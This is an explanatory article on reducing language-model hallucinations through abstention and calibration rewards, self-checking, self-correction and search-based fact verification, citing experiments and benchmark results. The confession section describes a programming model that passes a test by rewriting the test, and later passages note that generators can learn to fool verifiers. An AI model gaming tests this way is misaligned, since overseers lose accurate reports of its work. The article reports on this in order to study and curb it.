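Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. If eight attempts at a question produce one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the average score is −0.5, so training makes both the right answer and the abstentions more likely. If five attempts are right, one is wrong and two are abstentions, the average is 0.5, and training makes abstaining less likely. An abstention scores above the average exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones, so this reward teaches the model to abstain when its answer is less than 50% likely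 to be right, without anyone having to measure its confidence. Under a right-or-wrong reward, an abstention scores the same as an error, so training does not favor it over a wrong answer.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on a set of factual questions called CRAG. Without any documents to consult, it did as follows on the test questions:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
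|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" examples | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, TruthRL reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model guess far more, as Schulman's argument predicts. The "I don't know" examples reduced errors slightly but also reduced right answers by more than a third. TruthRL reduced wrong answers by 28 per hundred questions and right answers by only one or two.

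That last comparison slightly overstates TruthRL's benefit, because reinforcement learning also taught the model to answer better. Compared with the same training under a reward that only scores answers as right or wrong, TruthRL led to 41 fewer wrong answers and four fewer right ones per hundred questions. In the same comparison, Qwen2.5 7B, another open model, gave 56 fewer wrong answers but ten fewer right ones.

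The paper's headline result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from a version of the test in which Llama received documents to consult. Right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% in that version, so better answers and more abstentions both contributed to the improvement. On hard questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time and answered the rest wrong. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward gave wrong answers to nearly all of these hard questions.

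### How much an abstention should earn

The reward for abstaining determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *r*, answering scores better on average only when the model's confidence is above (1 + *r*)/2. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried several values of *r* on medical exam questions with four options in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. At *r* = −0.5 the threshold is 25%, the chance of guessing right at random, so abstaining never scores better on average than answering. Neither of the two small models they trained abstained at that setting.

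Higher rewards affected the two models differently. Before training, Qwen3 4B was right on 67.5% of questions and wrong on 32.5%. With *r* at 0.3, it was right on 48.0%, wrong on 10.3% and abstained on 41.0%. IBM's Granite 3.3 2B was right on 46.8% before training, but it abstained on 78% with *r* at zero and on every question with *r* at 0.3.

Granite's collapse makes sense if it had little ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Answering everything would have earned it about −0.06 points per question, while always abstaining would have earned zero. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones scores best by answering either everything or nothing, so a small change in the reward can switch it from one to the other. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be noise, but a jump to 78% is too large for that.

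On open-ended mathematics problems, the same training failed to teach Granite to abstain. Before training, the model had abstained on only 0.03% of problems, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. Goldberg had warned of this problem in 2023. Wrong answers still fell from 54% to 34% because the model got better at mathematics, with accuracy rising from 46% to 66%.

Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned Granite on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", and applied reinforcement learning afterwards. This version abstained on 39% of problems, answered 35% correctly and got 26% wrong. Per hundred problems, it gave 8 fewer wrong answers than the version that never abstained, but also 31 fewer right ones. In this case, making the model more capable was a much better way to reduce errors than training it to abstain.

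### Rewarding honest confidence

An answer with a 60% chance of being right may be useful to some people but not others, and a model that abstains doesn't let them decide whether to use it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to state its confidence with each answer. The model earned one point for a right answer. On every answer, it also lost the Brier score, which is the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

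This reward gives the model no incentive to give worse answers. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence is also *p*. The average penalty is then *p*(1 − *p*), which leaves an average reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². Because this rises with *p*, the model maximizes its average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence.

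A logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, would not work here because the model could score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn zero, while an answer with an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

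On HotpotQA, the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward answered 63.0% of questions correctly, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.37. With the confidence reward, it answered 62.1% correctly and the gap fell to 0.03. Most of this improvement came from the reward, since prompting the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the gap only to 0.34. On mathematics, similar training reduced the gap from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy.

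Discrimination improved less than calibration. The AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.50 (chance) to 0.69, slightly below the range Yona and colleagues found in published work, so anyone who used this model's confidence to decide which answers to withhold would still withhold many correct ones.

### Rewarding a confession

Developers can also train a model to report its faults after it has answered. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for cases in which a model breaks instructions or takes unintended shortcuts. The model does its task and receives the usual reward. It then writes a separate confession, whose reward depends only on honesty.

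Suppose a programming model passes a test by rewriting the test. It keeps the reward for passing even if it confesses, and it earns more if the confession admits what it did. On its alignment blog, OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line that pays people for turning themselves in. The company hypothesizes that such training will make confessions as honest as possible, and describes the method as an early proof of concept.

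A confession does not change the original answer, so it helps only if a person or program acts on it. In the work that Yona and colleagues cite, training models to confess also did not extend to hallucinations. Perhaps this is because, unlike a model that rewrote a test, one that misremembers a date may have no sign that anything is wrong.

### Incentives or technique

Kalai and colleagues attribute models' continued guessing largely to leaderboards, which discourage developers from training models to abstain even if they already know how. Developers choose data and training methods partly by their effect on test scores, and a company that trains its models to abstain loses accuracy on those tests relative to its rivals. This is a coordination problem, because all the companies could build more reliable models without falling in the rankings if the main tests changed together.

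Several results support this account. The consistency check reduced both errors and accuracy scores in all four frontier models. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the right-or-wrong reward reduced Llama's abstentions from 15.4% of questions to none, and scoring abstentions differently reversed the effect without requiring a new scientific idea.

Accuracy leaderboards may slow the move toward models that abstain, but they evidently don't prevent it, since developers are free to use other rewards in training. OpenAI released a small GPT-5 model that was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA but gave far fewer wrong answers. Google cut Gemini's hallucination rate from 88% to 15% within a year.

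Kate Soule, who directs product management for IBM's Granite models, doubts that better scoring would be enough. She told IBM Think that "there are always going to be hallucinations" and that models will need outside tools to catch unsupported statements. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, told the same outlet that developers could penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction during pretraining. He warned that this might damage the model in other ways, because nobody fully understands why ordinary pretraining works so well.

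The negative scores at high penalties also suggest a technical problem, since the prompts gave the models a clear reason to abstain. But the scores may instead reflect a lack of practice at abstaining when errors are penalized, if developers trained the models mainly on right-or-wrong rewards.

Poor transfer to new subjects is stronger evidence of a technical obstacle. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on six other sets of questions, which was still smaller than the 0.46 gap for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. When they trained on mathematics and first gave the model 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty, calibration on other subjects improved further, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

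Training on "I don't know" examples transferred much worse. Wei and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model answered 83.0% of them correctly before training. Afterwards it abstained on 91.3% and answered only 2.4% correctly. Abstention may not be the only cause of the drop, because fine-tuning on correct answers alone also reduced accuracy, to 16.3%.

TruthRL did not have this problem. The model was right on 84.6% of the same mathematics problems and abstained on 2.7%. On three other sets of factual questions, again without documents, Llama's wrong answers fell by 18 to 49 percentage points, and its right answers fell by no more than about two. Weak transfer therefore seems to depend on the training method, not on learning to abstain in general. However, these experiments all used models with two to eight billion parameters and may not predict how well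 the methods work on much larger ones.

The training experiments scored each response as a whole, which suits questions with one answer but works less well for long ones. If a biography contains 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 36%. With a penalty of 3, the model should withhold the whole biography, even though about 19 of the 20 claims would be true.

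Scoring each claim separately would let the model leave out only the doubtful ones. But the model could then raise its score by making only safe and obvious statements, so developers would also have to reward useful detail. They would need a verifier that can check every claim, and when it made a mistake, the model would be rewarded or penalized wrongly.

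## Whether checking an answer is easier than producing it

Abstaining reduces a model's wrong answers without adding right ones. To correct an error without outside help, a model has to produce a better answer and identify it as better. The fourth premise of the engineering claim is that identifying a right answer is easier than producing one.

### Puzzles, proofs, dates and essays

The intuition that checking an answer is easier than producing it usually comes from puzzles. A person can check a finished sudoku by confirming that no digit repeats in any of its nine rows, nine columns or nine boxes. Solving one may mean trying many candidates before all 27 conditions hold. On larger grids, checking takes modestly more work, while every known way of solving the hardest puzzles takes exponentially longer.

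In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that the difference in difficulty between checking an answer and producing it is becoming one of the most important ideas in AI. One of his examples is the code behind Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly see whether the site works. He also lists tasks where checking is as hard as producing an answer, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and a new diet takes seconds to propose and years to test.

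People can make answers easier to check by preparing materials such as an answer key or test cases. A model working alone has only the question, the answer and what its network has stored. How well it can check the answer with these depends on the task.

A completed sudoku grid contains everything needed to check it. In principle a written proof does too, but the checker has to follow every step and notice what is missing, such as a forgotten case. Doing this takes much of the skill needed to write the proof.

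Someone who reads that a minor battle took place on 14 March 1643 can't tell from the date itself whether it is right. They need some memory of the fact, although a memory too weak to recall the date might still be strong enough to recognise it.

An essay may contain dozens of such facts, and Wei points out that checking them all can take longer than writing the essay. A checker can split the text into separate claims, but it still needs some memory of the relevant facts to check each one. An essay can also mislead by leaving out important information, which checking its individual claims would miss.

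### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the premise into a quantity that researchers can measure. A generator *f* writes many answers to each question, and a verifier *g* scores them. In the simplest version, the verifier discards every answer whose score is below some cutoff. If *J* is the average quality of a set of answers, the generation-verification gap is:

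gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(answers of *f* that *g* keeps) − *J*(all answers of *f*)

When an answer counts as either right or wrong, *J* is accuracy. If a model gets 40% of its attempts right, and 55% of the attempts it keeps are right, the gap is 15 points. The generator and the verifier can be the same model. In the general definition, the verifier can weight answers instead of keeping or discarding them.

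A generator that is already 99% accurate can't have a gap above one point, however good the verifier is. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement:

relative gap = (accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) / (100% − accuracy before)

They calculate this for each question and average the results.

The experiments used pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model produced 128 answers to each question and checked each answer once. Almost none of the checking methods helped the smallest models on mathematics problems, though these models solved a fair share of the problems. Medium-sized and large models did benefit, at least when they reasoned before giving a score. With some checking methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation spent on pretraining, but the absolute gap showed no such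 trend.

The gap was close to zero on trivia questions. The largest Qwen2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered about 41% of them correctly, and filtering its answers changed that by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues had expected this, since a model that has never learned a fact can't use it to produce or check an answer.

In one experiment, language models solved four-by-four sudoku puzzles and then checked their own solutions. Each grid has only twelve rows, columns and boxes to check. Qwen2 7B solved 2% of the puzzles and gained nothing by checking. Qwen2 72B solved about 9%, and filtering out the solutions it judged wrong raised that to about 26%. Of all the models tested, only the largest gained much. A language model can fail at a check that is trivial for a short computer program, because it has to carry out the check by reasoning in words. Those models are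 now old, and newer ones can check harder puzzles, but the experiment shows that checking requires some capability of its own.

### Recognising a fact without recalling it

*The Future of Facts*, a later study by Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), found a gap between judging answers and supplying them, where Song and colleagues had found almost none. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. They tested whether each model could supply the right answer, accept it when shown it, and reject a wrong one. The models learned to judge the answers before they could supply them. When the models were later trained on unrelated facts, their ability to supply the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them faded more slowly.

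Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models, using stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor verify answers about thinly covered facts, and could do both for well-covered ones. The gap between producing and verifying appeared for facts with coverage between those extremes.

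GPT 5.4, for example, gave the right score half the time when asked about basketball games from around 2013. It accepted the right score 80% of the time when the researchers proposed it, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about a score, Alice is right, and each asks the model whether their own score is correct. The model will accept only Alice's score about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's about 2% of the time. In the remaining cases it will accept both or neither.

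Both studies can be right, because an average over thousands of trivia questions may not show a gap that exists only for half-learned facts. The studies also tested different mistakes. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own wrong answers, which it had already given enough probability to generate, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers. Recognition probably helps a person choose between two candidate answers more than it helps a model find its own mistakes.

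Recognition also has weaknesses. When Davidson and colleagues changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models began to give the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. Similarly, on weekly music charts, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than at rejecting another song from the top ten. More reasoning effort did not close the gap between recognising and recalling facts, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements. Davidson and colleagues nevertheless attribute the gap to how developers choose data and train models, not to a fundamental limit of the architecture.

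### What an imperfect checker can and can't do

Most checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. How much this matters depends on how often the generator is right to begin with. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. For every hundred answers, it produces these results:

| | Generator right 60% of the time | Generator right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 54 | 9 |
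| Wrong and accepted | 8 | 18 |
| Rejected | 38 | 73 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 87% | 33% |

The same checker can make a fairly good model dependable and still leave a poor one wrong two times out of three, even though its judgements are correct 86% of the time in one case and 81% in the other. The poor model is usually wrong, so even the small share of its wrong answers that the checker accepts outnumbers the right ones.

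Generating answers until the checker accepts one produces more right answers, but also more wrong ones. If every attempt has the same 60% chance of being right, the share of questions given a right answer rises from 54% with one attempt to 87% with repeated attempts, and the share given a wrong answer rises from 8% to 13%. More attempts can't raise the share of right answers above 87%, because the same checker judges each one and is no better at catching errors on the tenth attempt than on the first.

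Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right on each attempt, and a wrong answer loses one point while a right answer earns one. Resampling then does more harm than good. A single attempt gives 9 right and 18 wrong answers per hundred questions, for a score of −9. Unlimited attempts give about 33 right and 67 wrong, which lowers the score to about −33.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on short programming tasks. They checked programs with the small set of tests that came with each task, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to find which accepted programs really worked. In one task, a program had to return only the positive numbers from a list. A faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers but still passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers.

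Weaker models produced more of these false successes. Some produced so many that, even with unlimited attempts, they could not match what GPT-4o achieved in one. Later attempts were also riskier, because the models solved easy tasks within a few tries and then spent most of their attempts on hard tasks, where an accepted program was more likely to be wrong. When the harm from a faulty program was set at four times the benefit of a working one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

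Better checking can raise the ceiling. If two checkers make independent mistakes and the system keeps only answers that both accept, 81% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones get through. For the generator that is right 10% of the time, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 33% to 69%, and a third independent checker would raise it to 91%.

Much of that gain disappears when the two checkers make the same mistakes. If they wrongly accept the same answers twice as often as chance would predict, 8% of wrong answers pass both, and only 53% of accepted answers are right. An overlap of that size is realistic. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which come from different companies, were each more than 90% accurate on stock-market data, yet their errors coincided at over twice the chance rate. The overlap may be even larger when a model checks its own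 work, because the same network produces and checks the answer.

### Models that revise their own answers

Early attempts at unaided self-correction often made answers worse. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two |
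|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Previous studies had reported large gains from revision on the same kinds of tests. Huang and colleagues traced some of them to experiments that used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. This kept models from changing answers that were already right, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7% instead of falling. Another apparent gain came from unclear instructions for the first answer. When the task was to write a sentence using given words, the model scored 81.8 with a better initial prompt, and revising after that lowered the score to 75.1.

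*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the wider literature, reached a similar conclusion. Models could usually repair an answer when given reliable feedback, but prompting alone did not enable them to produce that feedback themselves. The survey found exceptions where checking was unusually easy. When a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately, and when it writes an arithmetic expression that should equal 24, it only has to work out the result. Training on large amounts of feedback also helped, but many of the methods needed more than 100,000 examples.

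*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) explains why fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections was not enough to teach models to correct themselves. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second, because it corrected 4.6% of all answers but changed 15.8% from right to wrong. After fine-tuning on written corrections, some models often made only trivial changes, or none. Others learned to correct the mistakes in the training examples but not the different ones they made after training.

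SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, in two stages. The first stage rewards a better second answer while keeping the first close to what the model would have written before this training. This stops the model from giving its best answer first and then repeating it. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first. On the mathematics problems, revising lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points before SCoRe and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. The model needed no outside help when it answered, but the training needed correct answers to calculate the rewards.

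Models may also be able to catch more errors than they do. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented the same error either as someone else's or as part of the model's own output, and models were much more likely to correct it when it was someone else's. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this blind spot was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's text reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

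*Self-Correction Bench* argues that models seldom start correcting themselves unprompted because their training text rarely shows writers catching their own mistakes. Adding one word recovered much of an ability the models already had, which supports the engineering claim. But the added word can only help with errors that the model would recognise in someone else's work.

### What revision does for newer models

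By 2026, revising had become less harmful. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models without tools or outside feedback. On average across the models, revision improved the results of every test, but the gains varied widely. The largest came on logic puzzles known as SAT problems, in which a model must assign true or false to each variable so that a formula holds. These are hard to solve but easy to check. Scores on the multiple-choice expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam improved much less:

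| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | Expert questions, first answer | Expert questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

(The Gemini Pro row combines Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the expert questions.)

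On the SAT puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite corrected more than half of its wrong answers and changed fewer than one in a hundred of its right answers to wrong ones, so it could evidently tell right answers from wrong ones. On the expert questions, it changed about half of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose, because it started with so many wrong answers that correcting fewer than a fifth of them outweighed the loss. That looks more like a second attempt than a check. Stav and colleagues did not test whether generating several independent answers with the same amount of computation would have worked as well.

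Gemini Pro gained little on most tests. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while reasoning, before they give their first answer. If so, the usual experiment misses most self-correction in current models, because it measures only changes made after the first answer.

Two other papers suggest that smaller models benefit less from self-correction. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) describes unaided self-criticism as brittle and suited mostly to large models that already reason well. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small models, including ones trained to reason, longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy beyond a certain point. The extra length may not have caused the errors, since a model is likely to write more about a problem it can't solve.

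### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to check proofs

Developers can also train a model specifically to check answers. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. A proof often has no final number to compare, but reinforcement learning on mathematics had usually rewarded a correct final number, which a model can reach through faulty reasoning. Models trained this way often accepted invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws.

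The team at the Chinese company DeepSeek first built a verifier, a model that grades proofs. They collected 17,503 problems that required proofs, had an existing model write candidate proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one. The team then trained the verifier to list a proof's problems and predict its score. The reward was one minus the difference between the verifier's score and the mathematicians', so the verifier received half the full reward for predicting 0.5 when the mathematicians had given 0.

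The verifier could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while hallucinating the errors it listed. To prevent this, the team had mathematicians grade the verifier's critiques and trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the errors in a critique were real and justified its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so inventing errors lowered the reward. The meta-verifier's average grade for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before.

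Next they trained a generator to write proofs, using the verifier's score as the reward. When the generator had to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed the reward to count both parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment scores highly only if its predicted score is accurate and the meta-verifier rates its criticism as sound. A correct proof that the model rates as correct scores 1. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the model accurately explains why it fails, and 0 if the model rates it as perfect. The model therefore gets some credit for accurately describing a failed proof, but it gets the most by finding and fixing the flaws before it finishes.

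As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new training examples. The team had the verifier examine each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every criticism. A proof received the lowest score any critique gave it if enough of the critiques giving that score held up, and a 1 if no criticism held up. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

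The final model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on DeepSeek's own verifier. Producing the proofs took a great deal of computation. For each problem the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks.

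These results are strong evidence that training can improve checking on difficult problems without an answer key. But the developer has to build a lot to achieve this, including expert scores, a second checker to evaluate the first, and thousands of critiques for a single problem. A proof can also be checked from its text alone, while fully checking a biography or a medical summary requires outside facts, and the same method would not give a model the knowledge it needs to check an obscure date.

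### Whether a better checker is a more capable model

Reducing errors and increasing capability are hard to separate in DeepSeekMath-V2, where the same network writes and checks the proofs. In each round of training, the team first trained the network to check proofs better, then trained that improved network to write them. Finding a subtle gap in an olympiad proof is also difficult, so a model that learns to do it has become more capable as well as less likely to make mistakes.

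In *Mind the Gap*, Song and colleagues also found that using one model to filter another's answers helped more when the verifier was more capable and less when the generator was more capable. This was because a stronger generator's mistakes were harder to detect. The verifier therefore has to improve along with the generator. Otherwise, a generator trained on the verifier's judgments may also learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

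Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The tasks best suited to training have answers that everyone agrees on, and a program can quickly and reliably score how good many candidate answers are. Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems of this kind, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones, by generating candidates and keeping the best. Wei's law is a generalisation from past benchmarks and has not been proven. But if it is roughly right, easy checking speeds up progress on capability as much as it reduces errors, so the fourth premise could be true even if reducing errors is not the easier problem.

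Some error reduction remains separate from improving capability. Song and colleagues trained models for several rounds on answers that the models themselves had approved. The models became more likely to solve a problem in one or a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. They became more reliable at problems they could already solve, while the range of problems they could solve narrowed slightly. The gains stopped after two or three rounds because the process added no new information. The effect of the word "Wait" likewise came from an ability the models already had.

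The difference between checking a proof and producing one is clearest on the problems that DeepSeekMath-V2 failed to solve. Shao and colleagues report that the model usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs of these problems, even after many rounds of revision had failed to fix them.

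## Checking answers against outside evidence

Training a better verifier won't supply a date the network never stored, but a verifier that can search the web or run a program can compare the answer with evidence outside the model. The premise that checking an answer is easier than producing one therefore needs a separate test when the verifier has such tools, and the result depends on whether the outside evidence can confirm or refute the answer.

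### Searching before answering

The usual way to give a model evidence is to find it before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A program splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the user's question the same way, picks the passages whose numbers are closest, and adds them to the prompt. Chatbots with web access do roughly the same with a search engine, and can search again if the first results don't help.

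Checking answers against outside evidence works very well for short factual questions, because a search can find facts, such as a person's birthday, that were missing from the model's training data. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 answered about half of the SimpleQA questions correctly from memory. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can reach 95.1% with reasoning and web search. About 3% of the test's questions or reference answers are probably faulty, so there is almost no room for improvement.

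Finding the right page doesn't guarantee that a model will report it correctly. Google DeepMind (2025) separated these skills in the FACTS Benchmark Suite, which it released with Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. One test covers recall from memory, another the use of a search tool, a third fidelity to a supplied document, and a fourth questions about images. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) put Gemini 3 Pro first, with an average of 68.8%. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists these launch scores:

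| Model | From memory | With search | Faithful to a document | About an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% |

On recall, 46 points separate the best of these models from the worst. With search, the difference is 11 points, so a search tool seems to make up for much of what a model hasn't stored. (The tests use different questions, so Claude's 43-point jump doesn't measure how much search improves its answers.)

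The document scores are lower than one might expect for a model that is given the text. They also have little to do with how much the model knows. Gemini beat GPT-5 by 20 points on recall, but the difference in their fidelity to a document was within the margin of error of about two points.

Retrieval can also fail because the program fetches an irrelevant passage or because the page itself is wrong. Fan and colleagues don't count either failure as hallucination, because they ask only whether a source supports the statement. If a model accurately repeats a mistaken web page, its statement is grounded but false. Grounding is a lower standard than truth, but it is much easier to test because the checker needs only the source.

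### Splitting an answer into claims

A system can also look for evidence after the model has answered. The usual procedure comes from two tools for evaluating models. FActScore (2023) splits a text into short statements that each make a single claim, then calculates what share of them a reference source such as Wikipedia supports. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (2024), looks for evidence with Google Search instead.

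Suppose a chatbot writes, "*Solo* is a 2018 spin-off film about Han Solo. Ron Howard directed it, and it won the Academy Award for visual effects." A language model first splits this into four claims: the film is a spin-off about Han Solo, it came out in 2018, Ron Howard directed it, and it won the award. The model also replaces each "it" with the film's title, because a search for "it won the Academy Award" wouldn't specify which film to look up.

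The model then writes a search query for each claim, reads the results, and writes another query based on them. SAFE does this five times per claim before the model decides whether the results support the claim. The first three claims pass. For the fourth, a list of that year's nominees includes *Solo* but gives *First Man* as the winner, so the paragraph scores 75%. FActScore and SAFE stop there because they are meant to grade models. A system that corrects text would also have the model rewrite the failed claim to say that *Solo* was nominated.

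Checking the paragraph this way only requires turning the claim into a query and understanding the results, not remembering who won. A model can therefore catch an error in an answer it could not have produced. The drawback is that even this short paragraph takes up to 20 searches.

The procedure also depends on what the search returns, which is only a snippet of a few lines from each page. A snippet that mentions *Solo*, the Academy Awards and visual effects without naming the winner could lead SAFE to accept the false claim. Fan and colleagues also describe the opposite mistake, in which SAFE rejects a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote that the snippet leaves out. In one of their examples, SAFE rejected a claim about particle physics that the full text of the cited review confirmed.

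### Real sources that don't support the claim

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard because older tests had become too easy for current models. On LongFact, the set of questions that came with SAFE, the GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of about 1% even without browsing.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. A second language model acts as the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The model being tested must cite a source for every factual claim, except in programming. To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 opening questions from each of the three other subjects and checked five claims per answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per subject.

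A checking program first looks for the source a claim cites and compares the details of the citation. If they match, the program reads the source to see whether it supports the claim. For example, one answer cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA and claimed that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but it requires questions whose answers don't change over time, so the claim fails. The program can open full web pages and PDFs, which lets it catch mistakes it would miss if it read only a snippet.

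The hallucination rate in HalluHard is the share of checked claims that fail either test. For programming, where models rarely cite anything, it is the share of answers that contain an invented package, function or argument, or a similar mistake. The results for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested with and without web search were:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
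|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus's average error rate, mostly because of large improvements in research and medicine. But Opus did slightly worse with search in programming, as did GPT-5.2 in law. Both increases are small enough to be chance, given the number of answers and claims, but there is no sign that search helped in either case.

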